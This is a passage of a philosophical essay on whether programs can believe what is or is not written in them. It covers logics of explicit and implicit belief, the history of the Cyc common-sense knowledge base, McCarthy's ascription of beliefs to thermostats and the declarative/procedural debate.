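I think Giordani's own objection is more serious for anyone who wants the logic to describe reasoning. A clerk might know that the bridge is closed, and that the bus is diverted if the bridge is closed. When she wonders whether the bus is diverted, she is aware of the sentence "the bus is diverted", which follows from what she believes. So on Fagin and Halpern's definition she already explicitly believes it, even while she is trying to work it out. Giordani also mentions Gottlob Frege, who believed a principle called Law V until it turned out to imply a contradiction. A contradictory principle is true in no world, so in the usual version of the awareness logic Frege could never have believed it.

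*In Praise of Belief Bases* (Lorini 2018) starts from the stored sentences instead. An agent explicitly believes a sentence if it is in the agent's belief base, and implicitly believes whatever is true in every state that satisfies both the base and the common ground. The common ground is what all the agents take for granted. An agent whose base contains just p and ¬p ∨ q believes q implicitly but not explicitly. The clerk can wonder about q indefinitely without explicitly believing it, because wondering doesn't add it to her base.

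In Lorini's example, two agents each have p in their bases, and "if p then q" is in the common ground, so both implicitly believe q. The first agent's base also contains the sentence that the second believes p, so the first implicitly believes that the second implicitly believes q. A program that has to predict what other programs will do needs beliefs about what those programs implicitly believe.

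The proposals give different reasons why the agent fails to believe q, and they also differ over the order of words:

| Logic | Why the agent doesn't explicitly believe q | Does it explicitly believe q ∨ ¬p? |
|---|---|---|
| Levesque | An incoherent situation supports p and ¬p but not q | Yes |
| Konolige, as reported by Reichgelt | No available rule derives q, or deriving it costs too much | Only if the rules allow the swap |
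| Fagin and Halpern | The agent isn't aware of q | Only if it is aware of q ∨ ¬p |
| Lorini | q isn't in the belief base | Only if q ∨ ¬p is in the base too |

Lorini (2018), in *Rethinking Epistemic Logic with Belief Bases*, showed how to translate the logic of belief bases into Fagin and Halpern's logic of awareness, so the two approaches are closer than they look. For a program, a belief base has the practical advantage that anyone can open it and check what it contains. But it again makes explicit belief depend on exact wording, which Levesque complained about.

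### What the idealisation is for

Logical omniscience is unrealistic, but Hintikka originally justified a logic that assumes it by saying that the logic describes what people can defend. If q follows from what someone knows, an argument could show them this, and it would then be irrational for them to keep saying that they didn't know whether q was true. Jago replies that people may be unable to follow the argument, or may reject the logic it uses. Once the definition of "indefensible" allows for this, calling someone's position indefensible only means that q can be proved from what they know, so it no longer explains why the logic should apply to knowledge.

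Klassen and colleagues quote the philosopher Robert Stalnaker on a deeper problem. An omniscient agent has no reason to compute anything, because it already has every answer. He found it hard to see the use of a logic of knowledge that ignored reasoning and computing.

A designer can use the notion of implicit belief to work out what a knowledge base commits its users to. If the colour list implies that a painted door has the colour of its wood, something on the list is wrong, even if the program never derives this. But Reichgelt argued that treating everything that follows from an agent's beliefs as believed gives wrong predictions when a program has to reason about others whose time is limited. A route planner that expected every driver to work out all the effects of a closed bridge would mispredict where they drive and send its van down the wrong roads.

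Klassen and colleagues propose an infinite series of levels of belief as a compromise. A sentence is at level *k* if an agent can confirm it with at most *k* units of effort. Effort goes into splitting into cases, assuming first that some atomic sentence is true and then that it is false. Combining a single fact with a clause takes no effort, so q is at level 0 in the bridge example.

Here is a case that takes some effort:

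```
Stored:   the bridge or the tunnel is closed
          if the bridge or the tunnel is closed, the ferry is full

Suppose the bridge is closed.
          Then the ferry is full.
Suppose the bridge is not closed.
          Then the tunnel is closed.
          Then the ferry is full.
```

"The ferry is full" first appears at level 1, because it follows in both cases without further splitting. Each extra level can double the number of cases, so ten levels can produce 1,024. A program with modus ponens could instead match the whole first sentence and finish in one step, so any measure of effort depends on which steps are easy for a given procedure.

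Schwarz would probably want more than a limit on effort. He considers models that divide a person's information into separate fragments, an idea he traces to the philosopher David Lewis. Fagin and Halpern proposed a similar model, in which an agent has several clusters of beliefs that may contradict each other. If p is in one cluster and ¬p ∨ q in another, the agent can fail to infer q. Schwarz thinks fragmentation is promising but crude. People can often put two or three facts together but not seven or eight, and the fragmentation models he knows of don't account for this.

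Levels of belief do better here because they allow an agent to solve a short problem and fail at a longer one of the same kind. But Schwarz points out that a person may also fail because the information is in the wrong format or badly indexed. Programs can fail for the same reasons. A program that reasons from a short working list, as Green's QA3 did, can miss a one-step conclusion if it never brings the right two sentences together. The builders of Cyc added specialised inference engines partly because general deduction was too slow. Two programs with the same sentences and rules can therefore differ in what they work out in time to use. Schwarz suspects that there may be no simple general theory of such differences, and he warns against assuming that the information is stored as sentences.

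### Zebras and overcoats

Philosophers have discussed a version of this problem that doesn't depend much on difficult deductions. Do you believe that wild zebras don't wear overcoats? Most people say yes at once. They have probably never considered the matter before, but it would be odd to say they have just learned something about zebras. Nor is it likely that they had already stored a sentence about zebras and overcoats, along with others about giraffes and raincoats.

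Daniel Dennett, whose example this is, suggested that a person might have a core of stored beliefs and a mechanism that derives others when they are needed. On this proposal, people also believe what they can readily derive from the core. They know that wild animals don't wear clothes and that overcoats are clothes, so they can easily conclude that wild zebras don't wear overcoats. This notion of belief falls between Levesque's two. It is broader than counting only the stored sentences, which would leave out the conclusion about zebras, and narrower than counting everything that follows from them, which would include the solution to chess.

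William Lycan objected that being ready to give an answer isn't the same as already believing it. A question can prompt somebody to form an opinion on the spot. Suppose Ann knows that the number 7 bus is on diversion and that her sister takes it home. When a colleague asks whether her sister will be late, Ann says, "Oh no, she will!" and changes the time of their dinner. The conclusion was as easy to derive as the one about zebras, but until her colleague asked, Ann had been planning dinner as if her sister would be on time.

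The number of steps can't explain the difference between Ann's sister and the zebras, but what people do without being asked is a better guide. Someone who came across a zebra in an overcoat would be astonished without being asked about zebras first. Ann would have let the dinner get cold if nobody had asked her. A conclusion that someone can readily derive therefore seems to count as a belief only if they derive it when it matters, and not just when somebody asks.

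A program can meet this condition within a narrow range of tasks. When the picture-painting version of the list program comes to a lawn, it derives that grass is green and picks the right tube of paint. Storing color(grass, green) as well would save a little time but wouldn't change the picture. If we say that this program believes snow is white, we have little reason to deny that it believes grass is green. A program that stores the rules of chess but could never finish working out whether White can force a win has no belief either way, because the answer can't affect any of its moves.

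## What did Cyc show about hand-written knowledge?

The programs in the last few sections needed only a handful of sentences about colours, buses or the way to the airport. In 1984 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began a project to write millions of such sentences. He called it Cyc, from "encyclopedia", and wanted it to hold the common sense that people take for granted. He expected that once it held enough, it could learn the rest by reading.

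Lenat came to this idea through two of his own programs. AM, from 1976, combined mathematical concepts to make new ones, and its successor EURISKO also invented new rules of thumb for making discoveries. Both produced interesting results at first and then ran out of them. Lenat saw a similar limit in expert systems, which apply rules collected from specialists. In *CYC-O*, an interview with WIRED, he said he had noticed in about 1983 that almost every branch of AI was limited by the same problem, a lack of common sense. A program for diagnosing skin diseases might diagnose measles if it were given a description of a rusty car with reddish spots.

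### Writing down what nobody writes down

*CYC* (Lenat, 1995) gives examples of sentences that a reader can't interpret without such knowledge. The pen in "The box is in the pen" is an enclosure, while the one in "The pen is in the box" is for writing. If Mary pours water into a kettle and later into her cup, someone translating this into Japanese has to know that the water was cold the first time and hot the second, because Japanese has different words for cold and hot water. Lenat thought statistics about which words occur together could not settle such cases.

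The team began by encoding encyclopedia articles, but soon realised that it needed the knowledge the articles left out. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) describes the later method. For example, a worker reads that a horse went into a barn while its head was still wet. Readers know at once that the head is the horse's, and if "roof" replaces "head", they know that the roof is the barn's. So the worker writes down that horses have heads and that barns have roofs but no heads, then looks for the most general version that is still usually true, such as that animals have heads.

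Generalising saves a lot of work. The Cyc team would have needed about a hundred million separate rules to cover the fact that no moose is a mouse and similar facts about 10,000 kinds of living things. Instead, they gave Cyc the standard biological classification and a single rule to assume that two groups share no members unless one falls under the other.

### Forecasts and costs

In 1985 Lenat and his colleagues planned to encode 400 encyclopedia articles of different kinds by 1988 and another 30,000 by 1993, which they thought would take about 150 person-years. Later forecasts were more ambitious:

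| Year | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1989–1991 | By about 1995, at around 10 million facts, Cyc would learn faster by reading than from people typing. By about 2000 nobody would think of having a computer without it. | In 1995 the team was still writing assertions by hand and had about a million. |
| 1995 | Cyc would begin to learn by itself, from reading and its own discoveries, within ten years. | It had not done so by 2005. |
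| 2001 | Volunteers on the internet would add 10 million assertions in 2002. Cyc would have 100 million by 2007, and everything humanity knows by 2011. | Cyc had about 30 million two decades later. Cycorp withdrew OpenCyc, its free public version, in 2017. |

In 2016, however, Lenat told MIT Technology Review that one reason for selling Cyc more widely was its "doneness" (*An AI with 30 years worth of knowledge finally goes to work*). He said most of what remained to add belonged to particular fields such as finance and oncology.

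The 1995 paper put the effort by then at 100 person-years, and by 2001 the project had used about 500 person-years and $50 million. Lenat and Marcus report 2,000 person-years and tens of millions of assertions by 2023. According to the summary quoted in *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), Yuxi Liu, who wrote a long history of the project from archives, estimated that it had produced about 30 million assertions and cost $200 million, which is roughly seven dollars an assertion.

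The number of assertions is a poor measure of how much Cyc can work out, though. The rule about biological groups, for example, is one assertion that replaces a hundred million others. A team that found many such rules could make the knowledge base both smaller and more useful.

### An assertion in CycL

The team first stored knowledge as frames, which are records with a slot for each property of a thing. Frames turned out to be too limited for sentences such as "Jane believes that everyone has a secret", so by the end of the 1980s the team had moved to a logical language called CycL. This is one of its basic rules:

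```
(#$implies
    (#$and
        (#$isa ?OBJ ?SUBSET)
        (#$genls ?SUBSET ?SUPERSET))
    (#$isa ?OBJ ?SUPERSET))
```

Each pair of brackets encloses a relation or connective, followed by whatever it applies to. The prefix #$ marks a fixed name in Cyc's vocabulary, and a question mark marks a variable. The rule has no written quantifiers because an unquantified variable in CycL covers everything. #$isa relates a thing to a collection it belongs to, and #$genls relates a collection to a broader one that contains it. The connective #$implies means "if … then", and #$and means "and". So the rule means that if a thing belongs to one collection, and a second collection contains the first, then the thing also belongs to the second.

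If ?OBJ is Fido, ?SUBSET is the collection of dogs and ?SUPERSET is the collection of mammals, the rule implies that Fido is a mammal. The notation used earlier expressed "every dog is a mammal" as a rule with an arrow. CycL can make statements about collections, so it records the same fact as a simple entry, (#$genls #$Dog #$Mammal), and a single rule serves every pair of collections. It also has separate names for the two relations that programmers used to combine in the "is a" links McDermott complained about. Fido is a member of the collection of dogs, whereas the collection of dogs is a subset of the collection of mammals.

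Some choices of this kind took philosophical work. Cyc follows the philosopher Donald Davidson and gives an event a name of its own. To record that John gave Mary a book, it names the giving and uses separate assertions to state who gave, who received and what changed hands. Somebody can later add that this happened last August, in the library, as a present, without altering those assertions. A single relation with three places, for John, Mary and the book, would leave nowhere to add these details.

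CycL also allows statements about other statements and about what the inference procedures are currently doing. Smith had wanted programs to be able to represent their own reasoning in this way.

### Contexts and defaults

Every assertion in Cyc belongs to a context, which the team calls a microtheory. The knowledge base can therefore include, without contradiction, the assertion that there are Jedi in the context of Star Wars and the assertion that there are none in the context of the real world. Lenat and Marcus put the number of named contexts at about 10,000, including some for what a particular person or group believes.

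A microtheory works much like the heading "suppose" in the what-if store, since Cyc does not treat an assertion filed under Star Wars as true of the world. It also prevents the problem of the two clerks whose conflicting reports about the bridge would make a classical database imply everything. When a new assertion seems to contradict an old one, a software tool alerts the person entering it, who can put the two in separate contexts, such as different years. Combining contexts is harder, because if P is true in one and "if P then Q" in another, the system needs further rules to determine where Q holds.

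Within a context, nearly all assertions are true only by default. Teachers mostly sit at work, gym teachers are an exception, and a gym teacher with a broken leg is an exception to the exception. Adding a premise can therefore remove a conclusion, which never happens in ordinary deduction. Cyc handles this by collecting arguments for and against each answer and then applying rules about which arguments to prefer.

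Lenat and Marcus give the example of Fred, a Spaniard who lives in Vitoria. Most Spaniards mainly speak Spanish at home, which is an argument that Fred does too. But Cyc also has the default that most people in Vitoria mainly speak Basque, and it prefers the argument from the more specific group, so it answers "Basque". (In reality most people in Vitoria speak Spanish at home. The procedure works as intended and gives the wrong answer because the default is false.)

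Defaults also weaken long arguments. Lenat and Marcus report that Cyc often produces arguments a hundred steps long within seconds. If each step held 99 percent of the time, and the exceptions were independent, all hundred would hold only about 37 percent of the time. The real figure may be much higher, because many steps have no exceptions, such as the step from being a daughter to being somebody's child. But even when an argument displays every step, its reliability still depends on the defaults it uses.

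### More than a thousand ways to draw a conclusion

A single round of inference from everything in Cyc could produce tens of billions of new statements, so the system can't simply deduce whatever follows and look through the results. A general theorem prover could in principle answer questions by working directly on the CycL sentences, but it was far too slow.

The team's solution was to store the same knowledge in several forms and write a specialised inference module for each. There were 20 modules by 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023. One deals with transitive relations such as "is located in". To find out whether Austin is in the Milky Way, a theorem prover might have to follow dozens of links from place to larger place, but this module looks up the answer in a precomputed table. Another module solves quadratic equations, and another balances chemical equations. The fastest module that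 can make progress on a question runs first, and the others then work on the simplified problem.

The team often built new modules after seeing Cyc solve a problem too slowly. They showed its reasoning to a human expert and asked how the expert avoided so many steps. The general prover remained as a last resort until Lenat and his colleagues noticed that more than a million consecutive queries to it had timed out. They switched it off in about 2013, and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a little faster.

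This makes it harder to apply Smith's second clause, that the readable parts must also cause the behaviour. If somebody deletes the one assertion that links Austin to the Milky Way, the system will keep giving the old answer unless it also corrects the table. In that case the readable sentence helped to build the table but no longer affects the answer. Lenat held that a designer may compile knowledge into a faster form as long as a declarative version also exists. But Smith's clause holds only if the two versions stay connected, so that changing the sentence changes the answer.

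### What outsiders could test

Vaughan Pratt, a computer scientist at Stanford, was one of the few independent experts to question Cyc. According to Stanford Magazine, he had a short session with it in 1994 and thought that neither its knowledge nor its reasoning was as good as advertised. *CYC: Building HAL* adds that he found the system impressive as an experiment but somewhat unstable. He had brought a list of questions, but he and his hosts hardly got to it because most were clearly beyond Cyc's abilities.

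A 2001 mailing-list post, *Re: IP: Birth of a Thinking Machine*, uses Pratt's report to estimate how much Cyc had improved. By then Cyc had 1.4 million assertions, about three times as many as during Pratt's visit. The writer doubted that this growth would have made much difference, since Cyc had seemed to cover less than a third of what Lenat's reports had led Pratt to expect. The comparison is rough, because shortly before the visit the team had cut the knowledge base to a quarter of its size by removing redundancies. Pratt's visit shows that Cyc fell short of the forecasts of that period, but one session with a few improvised questions can't show what share of common sense it covered or how well it performed later.

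Project Halo had a better design. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen funded it through his company Vulcan, and *Project Halo: Towards a Digital Aristotle* (Friedland and colleagues, 2004) describes the pilot. Teams from Cycorp (which took over Cyc in 1995), SRI International and the German firm Ontoprise each encoded the same 70 pages of an advanced high-school chemistry syllabus. Their systems then had to answer questions the teams had not seen and justify the answers in English.

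All three systems did about as well as the median human candidate, and encoding the material cost roughly $10,000 a page. The result is good evidence that specialists can turn a textbook into sentences that a program can use to answer new questions. It gives less support to Lenat's larger claim, because Cycorp's system did not score highest even though the others had no comparable stock of common sense. Common sense may help little with chemistry, in which case the test was a poor one for Cyc's main strength.

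Outsiders have had little else to examine. Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, who are sympathetic to symbolic AI, complained in 2015 that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of what Cyc contained or could do. Several organisations had tested it but kept the results private. Davis and Marcus could not even tell how much of the knowledge base covered common sense rather than special subjects such as terrorism. Without published evaluations, outsiders cannot tell how often Cyc answers an everyday question correctly, or whether doubling its assertions improves the answers.

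Cyc's commercial record doesn't show how much its hand-written knowledge helped. Its clients have included the CIA, Goldman Sachs and the Cleveland Clinic, where doctors could ask in English for patients with a certain complication after heart surgery. Lenat said in 2019 that the clinic's project had needed 120,000 new assertions, but that 95 percent of the assertions used to answer its queries were already in Cyc. If so, the project benefited from the kind of reuse that makes declarative knowledge attractive. But the figure is Cycorp's own, and a 2012 report on the clinic's system describes Cyc as one component alongside a conventional database. A client's satisfaction also wouldn't show whether an ordinary expert system could have done the same job.

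### Lenat and Feigenbaum against Smith

In "On the Thresholds of Knowledge" (1991), Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of expert systems, explained why they expected a project like Cyc to work. They cited expert systems as evidence for what they called the knowledge principle, that a program performs a difficult task well mainly because of what it knows about the task, and only secondarily because of clever search. They added the breadth hypothesis, that an intelligent agent in an unexpected situation has to fall back on more general knowledge or find an analogy in some distant subject. Because the analogy might come from any subject, the agent has to know something about nearly all of them.

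They also thought that no undiscovered mechanism of thought was needed. They proposed to test this by writing the knowledge down, running the program and using its mistakes to correct the theory. Their estimates of the size of the job all came to around a million concepts. One estimate multiplied four new concepts an hour by 200,000 waking hours before the age of 21. That is more than the total number of hours in 21 years, so the agreement among the estimates isn't strong evidence that they were right.

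Smith replied in the same year with "The Owl and the Electric Encyclopedia". He complained that Lenat and Feigenbaum had jumped from a truism, that intelligence takes a lot of knowledge, to detailed plans for a particular program, skipping the hard questions in between, such as what it is to know something and how a representation comes to be about the world. He posed a dozen of these questions and compared the answers that traditional logic, Lenat and Feigenbaum, and his own approach would give.

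Smith thought Cyc's designers had kept several assumptions of logic. They concentrated on what a system represents explicitly and treated the content of a sentence as independent of who uses it and when. They also made reasoning central and left out action. In his view, a system that understands has to take part in the world it represents. Lenat regarded the demand that such a system have a body as a kind of mysticism.

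Microtheories respond to the complaint about context by letting Cyc record, in more sentences, that something was true in 2023. But a program with a context for every year still needs something outside those contexts, such as a clock or an operator, to connect it to the right one. A person who thinks "the bridge is closed now" doesn't need to look up the year for the thought to be about the present.

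Early on, Cyc concluded that a bronze statue remained a statue after somebody had melted it, because it had an assertion that bronze stays bronze whether solid or liquid, but none that a statue has to keep its shape. For Lenat and Feigenbaum, the method was working, because the error revealed a missing sentence that somebody could add. A follower of Smith could answer that people avoid the mistake because they have seen and handled solid things, not because they have that sentence. From the same experience, they could say at once what would happen to a chocolate rabbit in the sun. Cyc's history doesn't settle which view is right, but its developers kept finding missing sentences for far longer than Lenat had predicted.

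### Joining Cyc to a language model

Lenat and Marcus finished a paper on language models in July 2023, a month before Lenat died. They argued that a trustworthy AI should be able to explain its answers, revise them when it learns more, and trace each premise to a source. They thought Cyc could do these things and language models could not, though language models could converse about almost anything. In one of their examples of failure, ChatGPT said that Romeo kills himself at the end of the play, then said there was no way to know whether he dies during it. Such examples soon go out of date, but the argument about explanation doesn't depend on them.

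They proposed that the two kinds of system check each other. Cyc could look for an argument against what a model had written, and a lack of similar text could cast doubt on a strange deduction by Cyc. Cyc could also generate millions of statements too obvious for anyone to write down, such as that people believe cats can breathe, and developers could train models on them. A model could in turn translate English into CycL to give Cyc new assertions.

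The authors tried the translation step with GPT-3, an early large language model. They asked it to translate into CycL a question about whether "you" had touched a blue object in Paris on a certain date. The output looked plausible, but it said that the date had touched the object, and it left out "you". They hoped that Cyc could repair such errors more easily than it could translate the English from scratch. They also suggested correcting the model with sentences that Cyc had generated from its own CycL, since their correct translations were already known. The paper reports no experiment testing this.

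It also reverses the original plan, which was to write common sense by hand so that programs could learn to read. After almost forty years, the hope was to borrow the ability to read from systems trained on text. Those systems now easily handle Lenat's examples about pens and kettles, which counts against his view that statistics alone could never do so.

Others have taken up the proposal, but Cyc's reputation has not improved much. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) calls Cyc's reception outside Cycorp lukewarm and suggests this may be because the system is closed. Liu concluded in 2025 that the project had failed. Cycorp has supported itself with commercial work since 2016 and has attracted little public notice since Lenat's death. But Ramanathan Guha, who worked on Cyc in its early years, told Stanford Magazine for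 *He taught AI the facts of life* that techniques rooted in Cyc, including ways of representing context, have affected most people's lives.

### What Cyc tests

Cyc did not succeed by its own standard. Around 1991, Lenat expected it to learn mainly by reading once it had about 10 million facts. Cyc passed that number and still depended on people to write its assertions. Defenders can argue that the threshold was too low or that the later assertions covered the wrong subjects, but the prediction becomes untestable if they move the threshold whenever Cyc reaches it. Lenat and Feigenbaum had themselves insisted that experiments should be able to prove them wrong.

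Cyc's plan had several parts, and the published evidence doesn't show which one caused it to fail. People may write sentences too slowly, the translation from English may be too weak even if the sentences are fine, or a system without senses may be unable to use the sentences properly. Cyc's failure is therefore evidence against trying to hand-build a system that knows things in this way, but only slight evidence against Smith's weak version, which requires only that some system can know things by means of such sentences. A machine that acquired its sentences through its own experience would avoid several of Cyc's difficulties.

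It is not clear that Cyc would have counted as believing its assertions even if it had answered every question correctly. It does far better than the bridge programs on Stich's test, because it can combine an assertion about horses with others about barns, ownership or the law. It does worse at responding to evidence, because when a new assertion conflicts with an old one, an employee usually decides which to change.

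Cyc is not evidence for or against the strong version of the hypothesis, which says that nothing can know anything without such sentences. Its failure doesn't show that people manage without them, and even if it had succeeded, they might not be necessary.

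## Can a program believe something that is written nowhere in it?

A system that believed something without containing any statement of it would be a counterexample to the strong version of Smith's hypothesis. McCarthy thought such systems were common. He had proposed a program that stores its beliefs as sentences, but twenty years later he argued in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* that a machine can have a belief without containing any sentences.

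### The thermostat's three beliefs

McCarthy's simplest example is a thermostat that turns the heat off when the room is a degree too warm, turns it on when the room is a degree too cold, and otherwise leaves it alone. He ascribed three possible beliefs to it, "The room is too cold", "The room is too hot" and "The room is OK", along with the goal that the room should be OK. He ascribed no other beliefs to it, not even about whether the heat is on.

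Such beliefs can be false. In *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines* (1983), McCarthy quotes an electric blanket manufacturer's warning that a control placed on a radiator will "think" the whole room is hot and make the bed too cold. He thought the quotation marks around "think" were unnecessary.

These sentences are not written anywhere inside a thermostat, which usually contains a strip of two metals that bends as the temperature changes. McCarthy explained that we list a machine's beliefs in whatever language is convenient for us, without assuming that the machine represents the sentences in any way. The same beliefs could be listed in English or French.

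The sentences also have parts that may have no counterpart in the machine's states. The thermostat's strip, for example, has no separate parts for the room and for cold. McCarthy saw no need to say that the thermostat understands the concept "too cold", because the structure of the sentence is "a part of our language, not its".

We choose which sentences to ascribe to a machine as beliefs, and McCarthy limited that choice with what he called a second-order definition, a set of standards for judging all the ascribed beliefs together. One standard is to explain the machine's behaviour with as few beliefs as possible, which rules out opinions about Waterloo and leaves a stone with no beliefs.

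He conceded that calling the thermostat's states beliefs achieves little, and that he did it partly to provoke people. He wrote that we wouldn't bother with the concept of belief if we had only thermostats to think about, just as we wouldn't bother with the concept of number if we had only zero and one. But the same three beliefs fit thermostats that measure temperature in quite different ways, and even a thermostat whose wires to the furnace have been cut. Saying that this last thermostat knows the room is too cold but can't switch on the heat is a good start on repairing it.

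### When the program's listing is available

Anyone with a program's complete listing can in principle work out what it will do without mentioning beliefs. McCarthy gave six reasons for ascribing them anyway:

1. The listing doesn't include the program's current state, and what we can find out about that state may be easiest to express as beliefs and goals.
2. A simulation might be a billion times too slow, or need facts about the surroundings that nobody has.
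3. Beliefs may support general conclusions about the program that no finite number of simulations could establish.
4. Beliefs and goals may be easier to understand than the code.
5. The designer probably had something like them in mind, so a programmer can often diagnose a fault as a false belief and then look for the code responsible.
6. A difference in beliefs may be the best description of how two programs differ.

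One of his examples is a time-sharing system, which divides a computer's time among many users. If it won't run a user's program, perhaps it believes that the user has just had a turn or has used up a quota. People can often test such guesses while knowing very little about how the system works. The belief that the user has just had a turn might be only a number in a table.

Guesses about a machine's beliefs can also be wrong. When McCarthy's house was too hot upstairs, he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat believed it was too cold there, or the furnace's thermostat believed the water was too cold. Neither did, because the cause was a stuck valve that kept a controller from shutting off the hot water. We are therefore less free in choosing which beliefs to ascribe to a machine than in choosing the language to express them.

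McCarthy said all six reasons come from limits on what we can find out and work out. He thought even complete knowledge of physics would not remove the need for belief. He imagined robots that live in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by a few fixed rules. The robots know these rules and the state in which their world began, but any simulation they run is slower than the world, so it can never catch up with the present. McCarthy claimed without proof that a successful robot would have to predict the other robots from their beliefs and goals.

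Even an indispensable way of talking might not describe anything real in the machine. In *Representation and Rationality*, Kirsh (1983) argued that states of knowledge are real and do not depend on the observer, and that they are potentially as robust as any states in science. But he denied that this commits anyone to inner sentences, which he considered only one of many ways for a system to use what it knows. Someone can therefore accept that beliefs are real and still reject the strong version.

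### Why McCarthy still wanted stored sentences

McCarthy's position in 1979 is consistent with the Advice Taker, which needs only the weak version. He still regarded a program that stores sentences and acts on its conclusions as a major route to AI. He hoped the stored sentences would qualify as such a program's beliefs under his definition, and admitted he would be embarrassed if an entirely different set fit the definition as well or better.

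A program could believe something written nowhere in it if its stored sentences had no effect. Suppose a route planner contains closed(bridge), but a bug makes it skip that entry, so it keeps sending its van over the bridge. The belief that the bridge is open then explains the van's route better than the stored sentence does.

McCarthy did not expect everything in his program to be a sentence. A camera image might be a 512 by 512 array of points, each with three colour values, and a method for solving a problem might be an ordinary procedure. Sentences would describe what the arrays represented and what the procedures did.

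The program would also need sentences about what other systems believe, though it often wouldn't know how those systems store information. It might record believes(thermostat, cold(room)) and conclude that the furnace is about to start. The program would store this sentence in its memory, but the thermostat wouldn't need to store anything like it.

### The chess program and its queen

In "A Cure for the Common Code?" (1977), a review of Fodor's first book on the language of thought, Dennett described a conversation in which the designer of a chess program complained that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". This is useful for an opponent to know, since they can count on chasing the queen around the board. The program explicitly represents many things, but no part of it means anything like "I should get my queen out early."

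Dennett didn't go into the code, but such a habit could arise in a program that prefers positions in which its pieces can move to many squares. After both sides have advanced the pawn in front of the king by two squares, White's queen can move to four squares. From h5, it could move to thirteen. No knight or bishop can gain more than four squares by moving. Unless something else outweighs this, the program will tend to bring out its queen, though its code treats the queen like any other piece and contains nothing about the opening.

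The instruction to count squares helps cause the habit, but we wouldn't naturally read it as a statement about when to move the queen. Deleting it would also remove the program's preference for active bishops and rooks, so under the deletion test it doesn't express this particular belief.

### Fodor's reply

Fodor answered Dennett in *Psychosemantics* (1987). He accepted that the program's belief is more than potential, since the program acts on it in game after game. But he distinguished the rules a system follows from the data it applies them to. The rules may be built in, but the data must be explicit, because a process can't operate on a representation that isn't there. If the chess program considers a line of play in which it loses a rook, it has to represent the position without the rook. Its tendency to bring out the queen requires no such representation, because that tendency comes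 from its rules.

This reply defends Fodor's theory well, since that theory is mainly about thoughts that occur as steps in reasoning. It is a weaker defense of the strong version of Smith's hypothesis, which covers everything an intelligent process knows. A defender of that version can either give up part of the claim by limiting it to beliefs that serve as data, or deny that the program has a belief about its queen.

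A defender who denies that the program has this belief needs a reason besides the missing sentence, or they are assuming what they set out to prove. Stich's test provides one. The program can't combine "I should get my queen out early" with other information to draw a new conclusion, and if someone told it that early queen moves are bad, it would have no contrary opinion to revise. It seems to have a habit rather than a belief, like a guest who always ends up in the kitchen at parties without believing that he should be there. The chess program is therefore not a clear counterexample to the strong version. But the test concerns what a state does, so a state that isn't a sentence might pass it.

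The reply also depends on a line between rules and data that programmers can move. They could remove the colour list's entry that things have the colour of what they are made of, and build that rule into the procedure that answers questions. The answers would stay the same, but Fodor's theory would no longer require anything in the program to state the rule. If the program believed the rule before, it would be odd for rewriting the code to end that belief. After the change, though, nobody could correct the rule by editing the list.

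Dennett (1988), in *Review of Fodor, Psychosemantics*, thought that people who reject Fodor's realism about beliefs could adapt Fodor's arguments for language-like inner states to their own views. He still approved of trying the simplest theory first. Biologists learned a great deal by treating genes as expressions in a language of inheritance, written in DNA, even if the details turn out not to match, and Dennett thought inner sentences might be a similarly helpful oversimplification.

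### Achilles and the Tortoise

An older argument, from Lewis Carroll's "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles" (1895), supports Fodor's claim that some rules have to be built in. The Tortoise accepts that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing. It refuses to conclude that the two sides are equal to each other until Achilles adds a third premise, that if the first two are true, so is the conclusion. The Tortoise accepts this too, but then wants a fourth premise, that if the first three are true, so is the conclusion. Each new premise leads to a demand for another, so Achilles never gets his conclusion.

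The same thing would happen to a program that had only sentences:

```
Stored:     p
            p → q

Add R1:     (p ∧ (p → q)) → q
Add R2:     (p ∧ (p → q) ∧ R1) → q
Add R3:     (p ∧ (p → q) ∧ R1 ∧ R2) → q
            and so on
```

R1, R2 and R3 are true whatever p and q mean, but adding them doesn't make the machine write down q. Something has to detect that p and p → q are both on the list and then copy out q. In the Advice Taker, the immediate deduction routine does this. A programmer could turn part of the routine into a sentence, but another procedure would then have to apply that sentence. A system that needed a stored sentence for every rule of inference could therefore never infer anything.

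Following a rule of inference seems better described as know-how than as believing that the rule is valid, since small children draw correct inferences without any opinion about logic. If it did count as belief, the strong version would be false of every system that reasons, because at least one such belief would not owe its effects to a stored sentence. If it is know-how, Carroll's argument shows nothing about beliefs like the belief that snow is white, which a program may still have to store. One built-in rule is also enough to stop the regress, however many others are on the list.

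### The declarative and procedural dispute

In the 1970s, AI researchers disagreed about how much more than this minimum to build in. One side wanted a few general procedures and a large store of facts, as in McCarthy's and Green's designs. The other side, which had many supporters at MIT, wanted to put knowledge into the procedures that use it. Goldstein and Papert took the procedural side in *Artificial Intelligence, Language, and the Study of Knowledge*. They argued that uniform methods of search and deduction had proved hopelessly inefficient on complex problems that required a lot of knowledge, and that a program must also know how to use its knowledge.

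They illustrated this with the sentence "John tickled the girl with the feather", imagining that each important word has its own active procedure. The procedure for "tickle" looks for the tickler, the person tickled and the instrument. In "John tickled the girl with the funny nose", it rejects the nose as an instrument, while the knowledge attached to "girl" allows the nose to be part of her description. But the "tickle" procedure can reject the nose only because it can access the information that feathers are typical tickling instruments. Even a procedural account may therefore need some facts for its procedures to use.

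Terry Winograd reviewed the dispute in "Frame Representations and the Declarative/Procedural Controversy" (1975). He had put much of the knowledge in SHRDLU, his program for discussing and moving simulated blocks, into procedures. He accepted the usual case for separate facts, but thought procedures were better for skills and for rules of thumb about when a fact is worth using. He saw the two sides as making different choices in a trade-off, because separate facts are easy to change one at a time, but a procedure can take better account of how they interact. He hoped that frames, the records with slots that Cyc's team later tried, would combine the advantages of both.

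Winograd treated this as a question of design, but it matters to the strong version of the hypothesis because both sides described what they built into their programs as knowledge. A defender of the strong version can try to read the procedures as statements. This works fairly well for a procedure that rejects noses as tickling instruments, but badly for one that clears the top of a block before lifting it, which is easier to read as a list of instructions.

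### Brooks's robots

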